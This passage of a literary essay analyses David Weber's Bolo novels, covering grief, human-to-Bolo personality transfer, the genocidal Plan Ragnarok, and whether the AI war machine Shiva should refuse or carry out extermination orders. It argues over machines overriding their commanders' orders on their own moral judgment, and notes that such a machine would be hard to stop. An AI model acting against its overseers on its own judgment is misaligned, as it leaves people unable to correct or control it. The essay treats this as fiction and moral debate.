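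There is no sign that grief makes Lazarus fight worse, and his systems check shows everything working at 99.879 percent of normal. The pair are weaker than they should be because Maneka refuses to link. This partly supports the manual, since her attachment to one Bolo has made her less effective with the next. But forbidding attachment would not have helped her after Benjy was dead, and she improves by sharing the grief with Lazarus, who is also mourning. He improves too, and feels something new to him, "joy for another's healing".

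### When a human becomes a Bolo

Later in *Old Soldiers*, Weber goes beyond the link. In a *Booklist* review that a reader copied onto the book's Goodreads page, Roland Green describes the "downloading" of a human personality into a Bolo. He finds the process convincing and says it confers "immortality of a sort". Another reader on the page says it "unites mind in machine forever".

The neural interface had already made it hard to separate commander from machine. Weber calls the linked pair "Maneka/Lazarus" and gives them the pronoun "she/they". Still, Maneka keeps part of her mind to herself and can take off the headset, whereas a personality that lives in the Bolo can't go back to being only its commander.

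This complicates the manual's rule that Bolos are expendable, because the rule depends on telling the machine from the human. Benjy knew he was the machine, and he closed the armor over Maneka. But if a human personality is inside the Bolo, sacrificing the machine may mean sacrificing a person, and an officer's refusal to regard it as expendable no longer has to be explained as a psychological problem.

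The transfer could also remove a safeguard. Maneka assures the governor that Bolos have long been programmed to refuse illegal orders, so that even if she wanted to be Napoleon, Lazarus "would refuse the role of the Old Guard". That protection requires the Bolo to have a mind separate from its commander's, so it would be lost if a human personality had sole control of the Bolo. The danger is smaller if the Bolo's own mind remains as well.

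The transfer is a generous answer to grief, perhaps too generous. It spares somebody the kind of loss Maneka suffered at Chartres, where neither Benjy nor Takahashi had such an escape. Green's "of a sort" is a sensible reservation, because a personality that survives in a Bolo has still lost its human body and life.

### Are Weber's Bolos too human?

Green credits the transfer with giving the novel a "warmer tone" than its battles alone would have given it. David Dyer-Bennet, a reader, found the Bolos themselves warm and remembered Laumer's stories as darker. He described Weber's machines as "pretty much fully human in moral sensibility and sensitivity", with superhuman stability and intelligence. He still enjoyed the book and called it "a great heroic yarn".

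He is right about the sensitivity and the stability. "Fully human in moral sensibility" goes too far, because Lazarus describes two differences. In the link, he finds that Maneka feels grief and guilt even for the enemies they have killed, which he calls "a quality I do not fully comprehend". Lazarus also can't keep questioning a decision once the evidence is overwhelming that it was correct. Maneka accepts that they had to let the enemy fire on the transports, but she will never fully forgive herself. Lazarus is as anguished as she is when they make the choice, but he doesn't go on blaming himself and doesn't envy her for doing so.

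Lazarus may overstate the second difference. He says that Bolos can't hold contradictory beliefs, yet he blamed himself for surviving Chartres and realized this was irrational only when he saw the same guilt in Maneka. The difference in how he feels about enemies is harder to dismiss. He grieves for Takahashi, Benjy and the humans he was built to protect, but not for the Melconians.

Green's praise also fits the novel better than its body count suggests. The warmth begins well before the transfer, when Lazarus and Maneka find they are mourning the same battalion. The warmth doesn't make them gentle, since shortly afterward they let the enemy fire on three transports.

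Dyer-Bennet's more serious complaint is that the novel shows little distaste for genocide, apart from one worry near the end, even though its Melconians are understandable and brave. This is slightly unfair to Maneka, who takes no comfort from reports that Melconian planets are dying faster than human ones. But her discomfort doesn't change how the Concordiat fights, and the Bolo who shares her mind can't fully understand it.

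## The order to exterminate: "A Time to Kill"

Plan Ragnarok, named after the battle in Norse myth in which most of the gods die, was the Concordiat's campaign to destroy the populations of Melconian planets. In *Old Soldiers*, it stays in the background as something terrible that other units are doing. *A Time to Kill*, which appeared eight years earlier in Baen Books' *Bolos-Last Stand* (1997), is about one of the Bolos that carried it out. Readers who read the two in order of publication therefore already knew that both sides would lose Maneka Trevor's war.

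### How two states came to kill planets

The story opens with an extract from a history of the war, supposedly published in 4056 by a scholar called Kenneth R. Cleary. He calls Ragnarok insane but inevitable, and spends most of the extract explaining how it came about.

More than a century earlier, when nobody really expected a war, a group of admirals and generals studied what a fight to the finish with the Melconians would involve. They meant to show that it would be madness and that neither side would dare try it. Once war broke out, the Concordiat's civilian leaders treated the study as an "option" and demanded a full plan for carrying it out. The officers protested at first but then wrote the plan.

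According to Cleary, the war was a colossal mistake. The Empire cut off dealings with the Concordiat within six months of first contact, as it usually did until it had assessed a new power. The Concordiat's diplomats resented this and pressed harder for treaties, and the Emperor's advisers took their insistence as a sign of fear. Imperial analysts refused to believe the Dinochrome Brigade's combat record and reported it as disinformation. The Concordiat knew its weapons were better but had badly underestimated the Empire, which was more than twice as large as it believed and had over four times the navy.

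Nobody ever found out who fired the first shot in the Trellis system. Each navy honestly reported that the other had attacked. The Concordiat easily destroyed the Empire's frontier fleets, which frightened the Emperor into ordering victory by any means, including terror. The Concordiat was just as frightened when it discovered that the main Imperial Navy was still intact. It could build enough of its superior weapons to avoid losing, but never enough to win outright.

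The Melconians then killed all one billion people on the planet New Vermont as a "demonstration strike". The Concordiat's Senate launched Ragnarok only after that. But Cleary points out that the Concordiat had developed the strategy at least twelve years earlier, so the idea did not come from New Vermont. The Empire's operations suggest that it made a similar study, but any records it kept no longer exist.

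Weber has Cleary make the same excuse for both the diplomats, since it was "their job" to seek treaties, and the officers, since it was "their job" to plan for Ragnarok. Many people in Cleary's account do their duty, and planets die partly as a result. This is awkward for a Bolo story, since devotion to duty is a large part of what makes a Bolo admirable.

Was Ragnarok necessary? On the Goodreads page for Weber's collection, a reader called Wampuscat reads "A Time to Kill" as a story about having to do something horrible because there is "no other choice". In *Old Soldiers*, Maneka thinks either side can now win only by finishing off the other while a few of its own planets survive.

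But in Baen's text of the novel, Rear Admiral Sedgewood tells Maneka that Ragnarok takes up more than half of the Concordiat's combat strength, and his mouth twists as if the word "tasted physically sour". Most of the remaining forces are trying to slow the Melconian advance, and failing. Some of the forces that were killing Melconian planets could have been defending human ones like Chartres, though Sedgewood doesn't say so. Cleary does credit the Concordiat's deep strikes with keeping the Empire from using its full reserves against human worlds. That is a good argument for attacking the reserves, but it doesn't justify killing everyone on a planet.

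The officers in *Old Soldiers* also talk in a way that makes the killing easier to discuss. Maneka and the naval escort's tactical officer call the Melconians, who look like upright dogs, "Puppies", while Lazarus calls them "the Enemy".

### Shiva on Ishark

According to the Keith Laumer Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, the Concordiat's XLIII Corps killed all the Melconians on Ishark, one of their planets, but was itself wiped out. The only survivor was Shiva, a badly damaged Mark XXXIII who had killed uncounted Melconians on about fifty worlds. Like other Bolos, he takes his name from three letters in his unit number, in his case SHV, and he shares it with the Hindu god of destruction.

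Alex Shrugged, another reader on the page for Weber's collection, describes Shiva fading "to blackness and peace, at last" in his final battle. Shiva wakes later to find that microscopic repair machines have fixed much of his hardware.

In the decades after the slaughter, humans from a refugee ship, perhaps the last, found a small colony on Ishark, where Shiva's corps killed the previous inhabitants. The colonists are farmers with failing technology. Then a ragtag group of Melconian ships, which may also be the last, finds the planet. Shiva may complete Ragnarok if he destroys the ships, but if he lets them destroy the colony, the Melconians may complete their version of it.

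Shiva and the Bolo of Laumer's "The Last Command" both wake decades after a war, but only Shiva identifies the enemy correctly. The ships are Melconian, there are humans to protect, and his whole corps died fighting Melconians. This makes his problem harder, because nobody can talk him out of firing just by telling him the facts.

The story appears to end in peace. Roland Green, in a *Booklist* review quoted on the same page for Weber's book, writes that the Bolos become able to "mediate peace" between the two species. He says this about "With Your Shield", but he probably means "A Time to Kill", since the war is still going on at the end of "With Your Shield". Alex Shrugged says Shiva has to "teach compassion" to young men who have never known war.

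Cleary's history is also consistent with a peaceful ending. He publishes it on a planet called Ararat, which shares its name with the mountain where Noah's ark came to rest, and he blames both sides for the war. He describes how the Empire's silence looked "from a Human viewpoint", which suggests that some of his readers may have a different one.

The Wiki is only partly right to call the fate of two races Shiva's, or "his to decide". Shiva can hold his fire without anyone's agreement, but he can't make peace alone. The farmers have to accept Melconians as neighbors, and the Melconians have to accept a machine that killed their people on dozens of planets.

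Unusually for a story about a dangerous machine, Alex Shrugged's account has the Bolo restraining humans who have no experience of war. This reverses "The Last Command", in which a human with long experience of war has to restrain a Bolo. The same reader describes Weber's Bolos as protecting their commanders' humanity, "saving their souls even against mass murder". The young colonists may not personally have lost anyone to the Melconians, but they belong to a people who lost nearly everyone, and unlike Shiva, they have never seen what revenge on that scale involves.

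### Two reasons to refuse an order

The jacket copy of Weber's *Bolo!* describes a Bolo that must decide whether to disobey an order "that constitutes genocide". Nike also disobeyed an order, but she did so because the officer who gave it was a traitor and had no right to her obedience, whatever he ordered.

An order to exterminate a people is wrong even if the person giving it has the right to command. The Senate that launched Ragnarok was part of the Concordiat's government, so a Bolo that checked only for treason would have found no reason to refuse. The programming against illegal orders, which Maneka trusts, didn't stop Shiva and others like him from carrying out Ragnarok, so either the Concordiat considered it legal or the programming didn't work.

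Shiva might be able to use Nike's reason after all, because the Concordiat has collapsed. Cleary writes that the Senate began Ragnarok and that "God alone knew what fragments of local authority" were giving the orders by the end, more than thirty years later. Shiva could decide that the Senate's orders lapsed when the Senate fell. But he would then be sparing the Melconians on a technicality, and would have no reason to spare them if a new commander, such as a frightened colonist he had accepted in that role, repeated the order. He would then have to refuse because of what the order required, or obey it.

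Nike's reason comes from Laumer's idea of honor. A Bolo with this kind of honor, like the one in "Combat Unit", knows whom to serve and will keep serving under terrible conditions, but it need not believe that it owes its enemies anything.

The honor of the regiment will keep a soldier from massacring people only if the regiment's traditions forbid massacre, and Laumer's idea of honor doesn't require that they do. Human regiments can regard killing prisoners as a disgrace, and a Bolo like Denny in "Field Test" might refuse to kill civilians because the Brigade doesn't do such things. By the time of Ishark, though, the Concordiat had made such killing a regular part of the war, and a Bolo could have learned it from its own comrades.

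Comradeship may even give Shiva a reason to fire. He has lost every Bolo and human he served with in XLIII Corps, and he could see destroying the ships as finishing what they died for. To spare the Melconians, he has to care about something besides his own side.

### Fifty worlds

Shiva had already taken part in Ragnarok on about fifty planets, and there is no reason to think he was less brave or loyal than Nike or Benjy. In its jacket copy for *Last Stand*, Baen Books praises a Bolo's "indomitable drive to defend the human race against all enemies". Benjy has that drive when he defends Chartres, and a Bolo might well have it while wiping out a Melconian city, so honor of Laumer's kind is compatible with genocide.

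One obvious excuse for Shiva is that the Total Systems Override Program might have erased him if he had refused. But Nike knew about the program and still refused, and Bolos regularly risk destruction for their comrades, so the threat of erasure doesn't easily excuse Shiva for killing a population.

The other excuse is that Ragnarok seemed necessary at the time. If Shiva believed that humanity would survive only if the Melconians didn't, he may have thought he was protecting people. On Ishark, the two great powers are gone and mercy is easier because the war is over, so readers can fairly ask whether his conscience has changed or only his circumstances.

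In this case, though, mercy could do great harm. If Shiva had wrongly spared a planet during the war, the Concordiat might have faced another enemy fleet, but if he wrongly spares the ships at Ishark, they may kill the last humans anywhere. By the logic of Ragnarok, he has more reason to fire now than ever, so sparing them suggests that he has really changed.

Weber suggests that honorable people would have behaved no better in the first place. Cleary writes that the military were "no more proof against the madness than the civilians", and the Bolos evidently did no better. Dave Hill, a reader of Weber's collection, says that the Bolos show what is both "noble and heinous" in the humans who made them. Shiva is the clearest example because he was heinous first, and if he can teach compassion, it is probably because he has seen what happens without it.

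This is a believable account of how a soldier might come to refuse. His refusal does not help the people he had already killed, and no army could train soldiers this way.

### The freedom to spare and the freedom to destroy

A Bolo that can decide for itself to spare a people could also decide to destroy one. Lance attacked a comrade, and the Bolo of "The Last Command" set out to attack a city. A Mark XXXIII with the same kind of fault would be much more dangerous because it is much more powerful.

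Cleary's history gives Weber a partial answer, since Ragnarok didn't need any rogue Bolos. The Senate ordered it, officers planned it, and obedient machines helped carry it out. An obedient Bolo is only as safe as its commanders, who in this case had decided to kill planets. Obedient Bolos have done far more killing in Weber's history than disobedient ones, but there have also been far more of them, so this doesn't show that independent Bolos would be safer.

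The Brigade could also let Bolos refuse to kill without letting them start killing on their own. If a Bolo wrongly refuses, its commanders can usually send another unit, but nobody can undo a massacre. This is a good argument for allowing refusal in an ordinary war, but it is weaker on Ishark, where there is no other unit to send. If Shiva wrongly holds his fire, the colony may die, which would be as permanent as wrongly destroying the ships.

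The Bolo is less dangerous as a mediator than he would be if he simply announced a verdict, because he has to give the colonists and the Melconians reasons, and they can argue with him. But his 32,000-ton size puts unusual pressure on both sides to agree, and they would have great difficulty stopping him if he changed his mind.
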